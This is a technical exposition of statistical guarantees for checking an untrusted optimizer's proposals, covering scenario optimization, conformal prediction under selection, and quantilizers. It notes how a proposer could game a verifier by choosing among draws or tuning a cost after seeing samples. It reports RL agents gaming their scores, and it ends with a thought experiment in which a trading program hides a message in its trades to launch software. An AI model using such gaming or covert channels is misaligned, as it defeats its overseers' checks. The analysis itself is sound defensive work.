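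$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat p(Q)\,\|\,p(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_a Q(a)\ln\frac{Q(a)}{P(a)}.$$

The left-hand side is the first section's distance between an observed and a true failure rate. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far the proposer has moved from the starting distribution, and dividing it by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one candidate $a$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(a))$, the same penalty as with weights. If $P$ weights all candidates equally and $Q$ spreads evenly over a tenth of them, the divergence is only $\ln 10$, or 3.3 bits.

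Suppose a controller has a million possible settings and 100,000 of them complete every run without failure. Certifying one named setting at the 1% limit takes 1,673 clean runs, while certifying a random draw from the 100,000 takes 937. The term $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ lets the bound hold for every $Q$. Because of this term, a proposer that stays with $P$ needs 693 clean runs, compared with 299 for a fixed candidate.

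The limit applies to the average failure rate over $Q$, so an average of 1% can include a setting that always fails, as long as the system draws it no more than 1% of the time. The system also has to make the draw itself, because if a proposer names a broad $Q$ and then picks its favourite setting, the limit accounts for less search than the proposer did. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution, limit the bits of search by design.

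### Optimizing against sampled constraints

Many designs have continuous variables, such as the gains of a controller or the output of a generator, and the candidates can't be listed. Control engineers handle some of these problems with the scenario approach, which needs neither a list nor weights. Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, describes the standard form. A design $\theta$ consists of $d$ numbers and has a cost $c^\top\theta$. A function $f(\theta,q)$ is at most zero when the design works in circumstance $q$. The designer samples $N$ circumstances, called scenarios, and solves

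$$\min_\theta\; c^\top\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\theta,q_i)\le 0,\quad i=1,\dots,N.$$

The violation probability $V(\theta)$, or failure rate, is the chance that the design $\theta$ breaks the constraint in a new circumstance. The optimizer chose $\theta^*$ to satisfy the constraint on all $N$ scenarios, so the calculation for a fixed candidate doesn't apply.

The theory instead counts support constraints, the scenarios whose removal would let the optimizer reach a lower objective value. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, a free software tool for such problems, illustrate the method with the narrowest interval that contains $N$ sampled points. The support constraints are the leftmost and rightmost points. A new point falls outside the interval only if it is the new leftmost or rightmost point, which happens with probability $2/(N+1)$ by the rank argument behind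 conformal prediction. For problems that always have $d$ support constraints, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, use conformal prediction to derive an average violation probability of at most $d/(N+1)$.

A convex problem with $d$ variables has at most $d$ support constraints, however many scenarios the designer samples. The main theorem follows from this fact:

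$$P\big(V(\theta^*) > \varepsilon\big) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The right-hand side is the chance of at most $d-1$ failures in $N$ runs of a candidate that fails at rate $\varepsilon$. Optimizing over $d$ variables therefore takes the same number of samples as testing a fixed candidate with $d-1$ failures allowed. With one variable, the search adds no samples to a test of a fixed candidate that allows no failures. At a failure-rate limit of 1% and 95% confidence, the bound requires 299 samples for one variable, 473 for two and about 1,570 for ten.

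A weaker version of the theorem is easy to prove. Solving the problem with any fixed $d$ of the $N$ scenarios gives a solution that is independent of the other $N-d$. If that solution's violation probability exceeds $\varepsilon$, it satisfies all of the other scenarios with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{N-d}$. The solution to the full problem is one of the $\binom{N}{d}$ solutions obtained this way, because its support constraints determine it. By a union bound, its violation probability therefore exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\binom{N}{d}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-d}$.

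For a worked case, take ten variables, a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and a chance of one in a million, written $\beta$, that the guarantee is false. The rough argument asks for about 1,400 scenarios. Calafiore gives a simple sufficient formula,

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta + d - 1\Big),$$

which comes to 913. Solving the theorem's inequality exactly gives 643. A fixed design would need 270, and a union bound over a grid with 1,000 values for each variable would need 1,617.

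The theorem holds for any distribution of circumstances, even an unknown one. It assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from that distribution, that the problem is convex in the design variables, and that a unique solution exists. It covers only the optimum of the stated problem. Many other designs satisfy all the sampled constraints, and a proposer that has seen the samples could pick one of them, or adjust the cost function to make a bad one optimal. The verifier should therefore fix the cost function before sampling and check that the submitted design is the optimum, which is easy for a convex problem.

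### Waiting to count the support constraints

Ten variables don't always produce ten support constraints. In the "wait-and-judge" version of the theory, the designer solves the problem first, finds the smallest set of scenarios that reproduces the solution, and then reads off a limit that depends on its size $k$. Wooding and colleagues give the limit as $\varepsilon(k) = 1-t$, where $t$ is the solution between 0 and 1 of

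$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=k}^{N-1}\binom{i}{k}t^{\,i-k} = \binom{N}{k}t^{\,N-k}.$$

With probability at least $1-\beta$, the violation probability is no higher than $\varepsilon(k)$ for whatever $k$ turns up. With 643 scenarios and $\beta$ at one in a million, the limits are:

| Scenarios needed to reproduce the solution | Limit on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 4.5% |
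| 10 | 5.9% |

The classic theorem gives a limit of 5% for ten variables in every case, so waiting gives a lower limit when the solution is simple and a slightly higher one when it isn't. According to *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation* (2020), the violation probability approaches $k/N$ as the sample grows. The limits in the table are far above that ratio, mostly because they are allowed only a one-in-a-million chance of failing.

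The gain is larger with more variables. Picallo and Dörfler (2019), in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization*, minimise a linear cost over points in a ball whose radius is random. Only the scenario with the smallest radius matters, so there is one support constraint even with 30 variables. For a 5% limit and $\beta = 0.001$, the classic theorem requires 923 scenarios, and the wait-and-judge limit for that sample is about 1.3%. Picallo and Dörfler extend the theory so that the designer can use this slack to discard the most restrictive scenarios. In their example the radii average 3, and the best design with a 5% violation probability would use a radius of 1.35. The smallest of the 923 sampled radii averaged −0.21, and a negative radius leaves no feasible design. Discarding five scenarios raised that average to 0.49.

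*Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) notes that the time needed for counting typically grows exponentially with $N$, and that the resulting limits are still conservative. The tool by Wooding and colleagues removes scenarios one at a time as long as the solution stays the same. If the remaining set isn't the smallest possible, the limit is looser but still valid.

Calafiore proposes combining the scenario approach with fresh tests. The designer uses too few scenarios for a firm guarantee, checks the solution, and starts again with new scenarios if it fails. For ten variables and a 5% limit, about 210 scenarios leave a 40% chance of a solution that exceeds the limit. With a perfect check, the designer would need 1.67 attempts on average, and the chance of needing more than 23 is below one in a billion. A real check uses samples and can pass a bad solution, so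 its error budget has to cover all the attempts.

### Safe selection

Uniform bounds also allow a proposer to choose while it is still learning. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, tuned the controller of a Furuta pendulum, a pendulum on a motor-driven rotating arm. After each experiment, their program generated many random functions consistent with the measurements so far and formed a band from the highest and lowest values at every setting. The scenario theorem shows that, with high probability, the true function lies within this band at all settings at once. The optimizer could then try any setting where the bottom of the band was above the safety threshold. The optimizer never violated a safety constraint on the real pendulum. The guarantee assumes that the true function behaves like one of the random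 ones.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *InvEvolve*, apply the same principle to a language model that writes inventory policies, which are rules in computer code for how much stock to order. The verifier replays each candidate on past demand and records its gain, the cost of the fallback minus the cost of the candidate. If $\hat\mu$ is the average gain over $m$ replayed days, $B$ the largest possible gain or loss in a day and $K$ the largest number of comparisons the search can make, the lower bound on the true gain is

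$$\hat\mu - B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The procedure in each period is:

1. A manager names one of five classical policies as the fallback.
2. The model proposes a policy, sees its replay results and proposes another, for up to 60 rounds.
3. The verifier approves the policies whose lower bound is at least $\xi$, an allowance for the difference between past and future demand.
4. The system uses the approved policy with the highest *upper* bound, or the fallback if there is none.

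Step 4 can be optimistic because the lower bounds hold for all candidates at once. If the allowance is also large enough, the chance that the chosen policy is worse than the fallback is at most $\delta$ in each period.

Huang and colleagues tested the system on the 30 days after the data the model had seen, and compared it with the best of the five classical policies. On synthetic data, it beat that policy in 25 of 30 cases, against 13 for the same language model before special training. On retail sales, it won in 20 of 30 cases, and its costs averaged 9.2% lower in those 20. Two deep-learning methods won in 11 and 16. One of the system's rules orders more cucumbers when they are on display, and it cut costs by 23.5%.

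The 25 wins probably overstate how well the system performs. Its success rate on those 30 synthetic cases peaked at 83% during training, and the reported model is the one from that peak. The rate was 62% shortly before and 67% shortly after. The retail result doesn't have this problem. Neither comparison measures how often the guarantee fails, because both use the best of five policies in hindsight, which is harder to beat than a fallback named beforehand.

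The bound was hard to satisfy. With five classical policies, the policy already in use, and 60 rounds, $K$ is 125. The margin is 41% of $B$ for 100 days of data and 22% for a year, so a policy with a modest saving has little chance of approval. For short histories, Huang and colleagues used a smaller margin based on weekly averages, which they describe as a heuristic, not a valid bound.

Feedback is the more serious difficulty, because counting 125 comparisons is enough only if each new candidate is tested on replay data that the model hasn't learned from, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. In the experiments, the model improved its policies using their costs on the same 100 or 365 days of replay data, and a tuning program fitted each policy's parameters to those days. The search could therefore have reached far more than 125 policies.

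A description-length bound would cover that set, but shops don't have enough data for it. A program of 500 characters takes 3,500 bits at 7 bits per character. Reducing the margin to a fifth of $B$ for all such programs at once would take about 121,000 days of sales, or 330 years. Testing one committed policy on days the model has never seen takes 150 days for the same margin.

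## Conformal prediction when an optimizer picks the case

The bounds so far limit how often a candidate fails across many circumstances. Conformal prediction instead gives an interval for a single case, but its coverage is an average over cases drawn at random, and an optimizer doesn't choose cases at random.

Suppose a model predicts the quality of designs whose true scores all lie between 40 and 50. Its predictions are off by exactly 1 point for 95% of designs and are 20 points too high for the other 5%. A tester calibrates a 90% interval on 300 randomly drawn designs. About 15 of the errors are 20 points and the rest are 1 point, so the 271st smallest error is 1 point, and the interval is the prediction plus or minus 1. It contains the true score for the 95% of designs with 1-point errors, so its coverage is 95%, above the 90% target.

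A maximizer picks the design with the highest prediction it finds. Accurate predictions never exceed 51 and overrated designs get at least 60, so the maximizer picks an overrated design whenever its search finds one, and the interval then misses the true score. A search through 60 random designs finds an overrated one with 95% probability. If the maximizer can search all the designs, the "90%" interval has zero coverage.

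This also happens with real data. *Beyond Heuristics*, a paper on models that predict the properties of chemicals, points out that intervals can cover too many drug-like compounds and too few environmental contaminants while the overall coverage looks correct. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an analysis of drug-discovery data in which the allowed miss rate was 1%, but over 30% of the prediction sets containing only "active" were wrong.

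The repair depends on whether the optimizer chooses from a pool of cases that come from the same source as the calibration data or generates new cases itself.

### Picking from a given pool

For a pool, Jin and Ren aim for selection-conditional coverage. Let $j$ be a case in the pool, $Y_j$ its unknown outcome, $C_j$ its prediction set and $\hat S$ the set of cases that the selection rule picks. The requirement is

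$$P\big(Y_j \in C_j \mid j \in \hat S\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Ordinary conformal prediction gives the same inequality without the condition $j \in \hat S$. Jin and Ren's method restores the guarantee by using only some of the calibration cases:

1. Apply the selection rule to the pool and note a case that it picks.
2. Swap this case with one of the calibration cases and apply the rule again. If the rule picks the calibration case in its new place, put that case in the reference set.
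3. Repeat step 2 for every calibration case.
4. Compute the usual conformal interval from the reference set alone.

If the rule also uses outcomes, the swap requires the picked case's outcome, which is unknown, so the method repeats the steps for each value that outcome could take.

The proof adapts the rank argument for exchangeable data. It treats the values of the picked case and all the calibration cases as known, but not which of them was in the pool. The rule would have picked any member of the reference set in the picked case's place, so the picked case is equally likely to have any rank in that set. The argument requires that the picked case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, that the rule ignores the order of the calibration cases, and that the model is fitted to separate data.

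When the rule picks the highest predictions, the reference set consists of the calibration cases with higher predictions than every rejected case in the pool. In the design example, if the maximizer picks the best of 60 designs, an average of about 10 of the 300 calibration designs beat the runner-up, and nearly all of them are overrated. The interval widens to 20 points on each side and contains the true score. But a 90% interval needs at least nine reference cases to be bounded, so 300 calibration designs are barely enough. If the pool had 600 designs, the reference set would have about one member and the interval would usually be unbounded.

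Jin and Ren tested their method on 41,127 compounds from an HIV screen. They trained a small neural network on a fifth of the data, split the rest into calibration data and a pool, and picked the compounds in the pool with the highest or lowest predictions. With one common error score, ordinary prediction sets missed too often for the lowest predictions and too rarely for the highest. With another score, the pattern reversed. Their method reached the target coverage with both scores. Average coverage alone doesn't show whether prediction sets miss too often or too rarely for the picked cases.

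Another experiment used intensive-care records, with 3,000 patients for calibration and a pool of 2,000. The rule picked patients whose prediction interval for length of stay was no wider than five days. These intervals missed the true length of stay more often than the stated rate, and the new method had to widen them. A verifier might well act only on narrow intervals, since they look like a sign of confidence.

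A common alternative is to limit the false coverage rate, the expected share of picked cases whose intervals miss. This limit doesn't protect a verifier that examines one case at a time. Suppose a verifier examines one random design and acts only if the prediction is above 55. It acts 5% of the time, and the interval misses every time it does. The other 95% of occasions count as error-free, so the false coverage rate is 5%, within a limit of 10%.

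Jin and Ren's method, like others that condition on the selection, needs a known selection rule. If an untrusted proposer doesn't supply one, the verifier can use simultaneous intervals instead. The largest of 300 calibration errors is at least as large as a new case's error with probability 300/301. By the union bound, intervals of that width cover all 30 cases in a pool with probability at least 90%. In the design example, the intervals would extend 20 points on each side of the prediction for every design, including the 95% that the model rates accurately.

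### Choosing among models

An optimizer can also pick the model that makes the forecast. A tester with many pretrained models would like to use the one with the narrowest intervals, but those intervals may be narrow only because the model happened to do well on the calibration cases. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2026) explains that the intervals lose coverage because the selection uses the calibration cases but not the new case, so the cases are no longer exchangeable once the tester has chosen a model.

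Liang and colleagues cite a bound by Yang and Kuchibhotla on the loss of coverage, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models. With 300 independent calibration cases and a 90% target, the bound guarantees coverage of at least 79% after a choice among 100 models and at least 73% after a choice among a million. These figures are pessimistic, since the same formula gives only 85% for a single model, where the true guarantee is 90%. Lowering the allowed miss rate enough to compensate for the bound often makes the intervals extremely wide. Splitting the calibration data between selection and calibration is valid, but leaves less data for each.

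Liang and colleagues fix this by including the new case when selecting the model. For each possible outcome $y$, their method adds the new case with outcome $y$ to the calibration data and picks the best model for the enlarged data set. It keeps $y$ in the prediction set if that model's error on the new case is not unusually large. All the cases now affect the choice of model in the same way, so the rank argument works again and the coverage is at least 90%, however many models there are.

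When the error is the distance between prediction and outcome, the corrected set can be described simply. The selected model is the one with the narrowest interval, and $q$ is half that interval's width. Its close competitors are the models whose half-width would have been at most $q$ if the calibration threshold had been one rank lower. The corrected set contains every outcome within $q$ of the prediction of the selected model or a close competitor. If the selected model predicts 50 with $q = 4$ and one close competitor predicts 53, the set runs from 46 to 57 instead of 46 to 54. The correction adds little to the set when these models make similar predictions for the new case. It accounts only for the choice of model, so the new case must still be exchangeable with the calibration cases.

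### Cases that the optimizer generates

A protein engineer may train a model on proteins with known brightness, use it to propose a new protein that should be brighter than any of them, and want an interval for the new protein's brightness. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input). Data have this structure if they arise in three steps:

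1. Nature or an experimenter draws $n$ inputs independently from a distribution $p$ and observes an outcome for each.
2. These data $D$ determine a new distribution of inputs, $\tilde p_D$. The dependence can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as the order of the data doesn't matter.
3. The proposer draws a new input from $\tilde p_D$, and its outcome depends on the input in the same way as before.

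Tibshirani and colleagues had earlier solved the simpler problem in which the new distribution is fixed independently of the data. Their method weights each calibration case by the likelihood ratio $\tilde p(x)/p(x)$, which is how many times as probable the input is under the proposer's distribution as under the original one. The new case is weighted the same way and counts as having an infinite error, because its true error is unknown. The half-width of a 90% interval is the smallest error $s$ such that cases with an error of at most $s$ hold at least 90% of the total weight.

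The table applies this to the design example, with 15 overrated and 285 accurate designs in the calibration data. It assumes that the proposer has no preference among the designs within each group.

| Share of proposals that the model overrates | Coverage of the ordinary interval (±1) | Weight of an overrated calibration design | Weight of an accurate calibration design | Weighted interval for an overrated proposal |
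|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1 | 1 | ±1 |
| 10% | 90% | 2 | 0.95 | ±20 |
| 50% | 50% | 10 | 0.53 | ±20 |
| 100% | 0% | 20 | 0 | ±20 |

The proposer favors designs with high predictions, which raises the weights of designs the model overrates. Their large errors then widen the interval, so the tester doesn't need to know which designs are overrated.

The interval becomes unbounded when the new case holds more than 10% of the weight. The 300 calibration weights average 1, so they add up to about 300, and the new case exceeds 10% when its ratio is above about 33. A proposer that draws $N$ inputs from the original distribution and submits the one with the highest prediction has a ratio of at most $N$, so a search through 33 inputs still gets a bounded interval. A proposer that picks at random from the top 1% of inputs has a ratio of 100, so 300 calibration cases are too few to bound its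 interval.

### Weights that depend on the data

Fixed weights are not correct when the proposer has learned from the same data that the tester uses for calibration. The proposer's distribution would then have been different if the data had been different, and the weights have to take this into account. Take the $n$ data points together with the new one, $n+1$ points in all, and ask how probable it is that point $i$ was the new one. If it was, the proposer's distribution came from all the other points; call that distribution $\tilde p_{-i}$. The probability density of this history is

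$$\Big[\prod_{j \ne i} p(x_j)\,p(y_j \mid x_j)\Big]\;\tilde p_{-i}(x_i)\,p(y_i \mid x_i) \;=\; \Big[\prod_{j=1}^{n+1} p(x_j)\,p(y_j \mid x_j)\Big]\;\frac{\tilde p_{-i}(x_i)}{p(x_i)}.$$

The bracket on the right is the same for every $i$, so the probability that point $i$ was the new one is proportional to $\tilde p_{-i}(x_i)/p(x_i)$. This ratio is point $i$'s weight.

The weight for input $x_i$ is a ratio of two probabilities. The numerator is the probability that the proposer would have proposed $x_i$ if the data had contained the new case instead of case $i$. The denominator is the probability that the original sampling would produce $x_i$. The numerator depends on the new case's outcome, which is unknown, so the tester tries each outcome $y$ on a fine grid, recomputes all the errors and weights, and keeps $y$ if the new case's error is no larger than the weighted 90% threshold.

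Fannjiang and colleagues prove that this set contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for any number of data points and any prediction model. A direct implementation takes a lot of computation because it trains a new model for every data point and every possible outcome. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, two common kinds of model, the predictions are linear in $y$, so training $n+1$ models is enough.

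A tester with plenty of data can avoid this by training the model on one part of it, which fixes the proposer's distribution, and calibrating on the rest. The proposer's distribution then doesn't depend on the calibration data, just as with fresh samples, so the simpler fixed weights are valid.

### The protein experiments

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins. Two parent proteins differ at 13 positions, and earlier experimenters had measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations in both red and blue, so every protein the search could propose already had a measurement. In each of 2,000 trials per setting, the researchers trained a model on 96, 192 or 384 random proteins and then sampled a new one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \cdot \text{prediction}}$. A higher $\lambda$ favors proteins with high predictions more strongly, and $\lambda = 0$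 samples uniformly at random.

For blue brightness, the 90% intervals had coverage close to 90% at every setting, and at most 92.4%. Aggressive searches gave wider intervals. With $\lambda = 6$ and 96 or 192 training proteins, many intervals contained the entire range of brightness in the data, so they were valid but useless. The simpler weights that ignore feedback mostly gave intervals that were wider than necessary, but no theorem guarantees that they will never be too narrow.

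The interval widths also help to choose how aggressively to search, with a higher $\lambda$ meaning a more aggressive search. For red brightness, the average prediction kept rising with $\lambda$, but above $\lambda = 2$ the intervals widened faster than the predictions rose, so the whole interval became less likely to lie above the brightness of a natural protein. For blue brightness, this probability kept rising up to $\lambda = 6$.

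The second experiment used about 8.6 million labelled sequences for the protein shells of viruses that carry genes in gene therapy. A neural network was trained on most of them, and each of 500 trials used 10,000 others for calibration. Coverage was again very close to 90%. Almost no intervals were infinitely wide up to $\lambda = 4$, but at $\lambda = 7$ more than 17% of the proposed sequences had infinitely wide intervals. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest a value of 4 or 5 as an acceptable compromise. Both experiments drew their proposals from sequences with known labels and added simulated measurement noise, so neither tested newly made proteins.

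### What the weights assume

The guarantee requires three conditions.

The tester has to know the probability density of each input under both distributions. In protein design this is often realistic, because the laboratory creates the first proteins by random mutation at known rates and the proposer samples from an explicit formula. A proposer that improves a random starting point step by step has no formula. The tester can run it many times and estimate its distribution, but the guarantee is then no longer exact. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) provides methods for estimated densities, with a guarantee that holds only in the limit of large samples.

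As with PAC-Bayes bounds, the verifier should make the random draw itself. If an untrusted proposer draws 100 inputs from the declared distribution and picks which one to submit, the weights can be wrong by a factor of up to 100.

The overlap condition requires the proposer to propose only inputs that the original sampling could have produced. If it proposes an input that had no chance of appearing in the calibration data, the likelihood ratio requires dividing by zero. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, show that under a suitable convention the new case then gets all the weight, and the prediction set contains every possible outcome. This set is valid only because it excludes nothing, so a verifier that receives it should use the fallback.

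The derivation cancels $p(y \mid x)$, which is valid only if the same input leads to the same distribution of outcomes before and after the proposer acts. This holds for a protein's brightness, which doesn't depend on who proposed the protein, but it may fail for the result of a trade if other traders have learned to anticipate the proposer.

### Searches that run for several rounds

Most searches make more than one proposal. Bayesian optimization, a common method, fits a probabilistic model to the results so far, tries the input that looks most useful according to the model, and adds the result to the data before choosing again. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, ran it on two artificial functions with 20 input variables. The model's own intervals had reasonable coverage on a random held-out part of the data, but their coverage varied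 wildly on the inputs that the search chose, so a check on held-out data would have shown little wrong with the model.

Their remedy puts conformal sets inside the search. For each possible input, the model spreads a probability of $1-\alpha$ evenly over the outcomes in the conformal set and divides the remaining $\alpha$ among the other outcomes in proportion to its original predictive distribution. This steers the search towards inputs for which the sets have guaranteed coverage. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary Bayesian optimization.

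The likelihood ratios are hard to obtain because Bayesian optimization has no explicit distribution of proposals. Stanton and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish existing inputs from sampled proposals, and derive the ratios from its output. But the proposals depend on the conformal sets, which depend on the ratios, so the algorithm alternates between sampling proposals and updating the classifier.

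On the two artificial functions, the conformal sets covered the chosen inputs at very nearly the target rate, and the search found good inputs about as quickly as the standard method. These results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee coverage. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage theorem assumes the initial data are independent draws, and that this assumption fails once the search starts collecting data.

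Prinster, Stanton and colleagues closed this gap in the theory by proving that conformal prediction can work for any joint distribution of the data with a known density. Each data point's weight is the probability that it came last, given the values of all the points but not their order. Computing these weights generally means going through every possible order, and 33 points have about $10^{37}$ possible orders. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the same general form of weighting, with feedback covariate shift as an important application.

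For a search with feedback, much of the calculation cancels, but with 32 initial points and five rounds, about 52 million terms remain. Prinster and colleagues reduce the number by using only the most recent rounds. Using the last two leaves 1,332 terms. The shortened calculation is an approximation, so the theorem no longer strictly applies.

The approximation worked well in their experiments. They repeated the fluorescent-protein task with 32 initial proteins and added each new measurement to the data before the next proposal. Over five rounds, the new method stayed above the target coverage, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round method of Fannjiang and colleagues fell below it. The new method also maintained the target coverage for 70 rounds when the search chose the inputs about which the model was most uncertain. All these searches sampled inputs from known probabilities,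 which typical Bayesian optimization does not do.

Some of the intervals were still infinitely wide. Prinster and colleagues removed these by capping the probability that the proposer could give to any one input. They set the cap at the highest level that kept the new case's share of the total weight below $\alpha$. With the cap, no interval was infinite on the four data sets of the 70-round experiments, and coverage did not suffer, although the model sometimes improved more slowly at first. The cap rose as data accumulated, so the proposer could explore more freely later.

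### Using prediction sets to pick the policy

A verifier could use prediction sets to choose a policy, for example by computing a lower limit on the next outcome under each policy and deploying the policy with the highest limit. Each limit is then a score, and picking the highest one brings back the optimizer's curse.

Suppose each of 100 policies has nine past outcomes, and the verifier uses the lowest of the nine as the limit for the next outcome. By the rank argument, the next outcome falls below the limit 10% of the time for any policy fixed in advance. If the policies are all equally good and the verifier picks the one with the highest limit, this happens 43% of the time, or 27% with only 10 policies to choose from. A union bound over a fixed list of 100 policies brings the rate back to at most 10%, but each policy needs 999 past outcomes instead of nine.

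The problem is worse when the choice also affects the data. According to *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026), each deployed policy depends on past observations and determines the distribution of later ones. The observations are therefore generally not exchangeable, and guarantees with simpler assumptions don't directly apply. Earlier methods that put prediction sets inside an optimization assume that the calibration data come from outside this feedback loop, according to *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026).

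In principle, the weights of Fannjiang and colleagues cover a proposer that uses prediction sets, because they allow the proposer's distribution to depend on the data in any way. To compute them, the verifier would have to work out, for every altered data set, which prediction sets it would have computed and which policy it would have chosen. If the options vary continuously, a rule that always takes the single best one puts all its probability on a point that random sampling would never hit exactly, so there is no overlap with the calibration distribution and the prediction set is uninformative. A usable guarantee therefore needs a policy that keeps some randomness and stays near the calibration data. *Conformal Policy Control* uses such policies and reweights the calibration data to correct for their influence on the choice of policy.

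## Limiting how far a new policy may depart from a tested one

Tests of one policy also provide some evidence about policies that stay close to it. Suppose a verifier has measured the failure rate of a reference policy and accepts that risk, and a proposer wants to use a different policy. If the new policy never takes any action more than ten times as often as the reference policy does, its failure rate is at most ten times as high. This bound holds regardless of why the proposer prefers some actions or what data it has seen.

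### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a decision rule of this kind, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation, ranks the actions by a score, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that trades shares. A system that only maximizes profit does not account for whether its trades cause a market crash. Ordinary traders seldom cause crashes, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour would seldom cause one either.

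To build a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$, a programmer can draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution, score them all, and pick one at random from the best 100. Write $D(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ for its probability under the quantilizer. Throwing away nine tenths of the distribution and rescaling the rest multiplies a surviving action's probability by ten, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every action. Let $h(a) \ge 0$ be the expected harm of action $a$. Then

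$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_a D(a)\,h(a),$$

which means that the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the base harm. The two sides are equal when all the harmful actions are in the top fraction.

To guarantee a failure rate of 1% at $q = 0.1$, the verifier must show that the base distribution fails less than 0.1% of the time, which takes 2,995 failure-free runs of actions drawn from it. The table compares this with testing $1/q$ named candidates and letting the proposer choose freely among those that pass.

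| $q$ | Bits of search | Base failure rate to exclude | Clean runs of the base distribution | Runs to test $1/q$ named candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 299 | 299 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5% | 598 | 736 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,280 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.01% | 29,956 | 75,700 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.001% | 299,572 | 986,000 |

The earlier figure of 69 more clean runs per bit of search isn't directly comparable with the last column, because it counts test situations and every candidate has to run in each one. The quantilizer's test needs fewer runs in total. But testing named candidates shows which ones are bad, whereas a failure in the base runs counts against the whole distribution.

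The proof does not depend on the ranking. A proposer can therefore read all the test results, design its score around them and change the score every day. One test of the base distribution covers every such score, with no error budget needed for resubmission. But the verifier itself must draw the action, and it must draw from the same base distribution it tested.

No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If a policy takes some action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does, the bound would fail if all the harm were in that action. The policy therefore has to respect this cap for every action, and it maximizes its expected score by taking the highest-scoring actions as often as the cap allows. Picking the best of ten random draws also respects a cap of ten, but its average result is at the 91st percentile of the base distribution, compared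 with the 95th for a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$.

A common alternative is to maximize the score plus a bonus for resembling human demonstrations. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that an algorithm trained this way can still settle on a single action. If there are very many actions, the base distribution gave that one almost no probability, so the possible harm has no useful limit.

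### Objections to quantilizers

The bound allows any harm already in the base distribution to grow by a factor of up to $1/q$. Suppose human operators cause an accident in one shift out of a thousand. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would cause one in a hundred if the risky actions are also the ones that score well. MIRI concedes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Hidden harms and hidden benefits may then cancel in the base distribution, and the quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits.

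Carey splits an action's true value into its score and a hidden part. Suppose the hidden part averages −1 over the base distribution. If it is never positive, it lowers the average value of a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ by at most 10. If it can be as high as 5, the loss can reach 55, because the nine tenths of actions that the quantilizer never takes may all have a hidden value of 5, and the remaining tenth must then average −55. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee. A tester can avoid this problem by counting failures without letting successes offset them, because a failure count can't be negative, but the count covers only failures that the tester recognises.

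Carey also tried quantilizers on three control tasks where the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward, so the reinforcement-learning agent leaned and fell over. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the designer had ruled out but the score rewarded. Carey built the quantilizers by training networks to copy the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three tasks, they beat the agents that maximized the score.

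A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and it copied just the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including the pinball game, the only one of the three where the theory gives a guarantee. Even there, the bound didn't strictly apply, because the networks only approximate the ideal quantilizer. These results are good evidence against maximizing a bad score, but weak evidence that quantilizing improves on imitation.

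Harm can also accumulate over repeated choices. Ten decisions with $q = 0.1$ can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. In one thought experiment, a program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. With $q = 0.5$, the program can choose either trade every time, so a million trades can encode any million-bit message. If another computer records the trades and runs the record as software, the program can launch any software that fits in the record, although each trade on its own is harmless.

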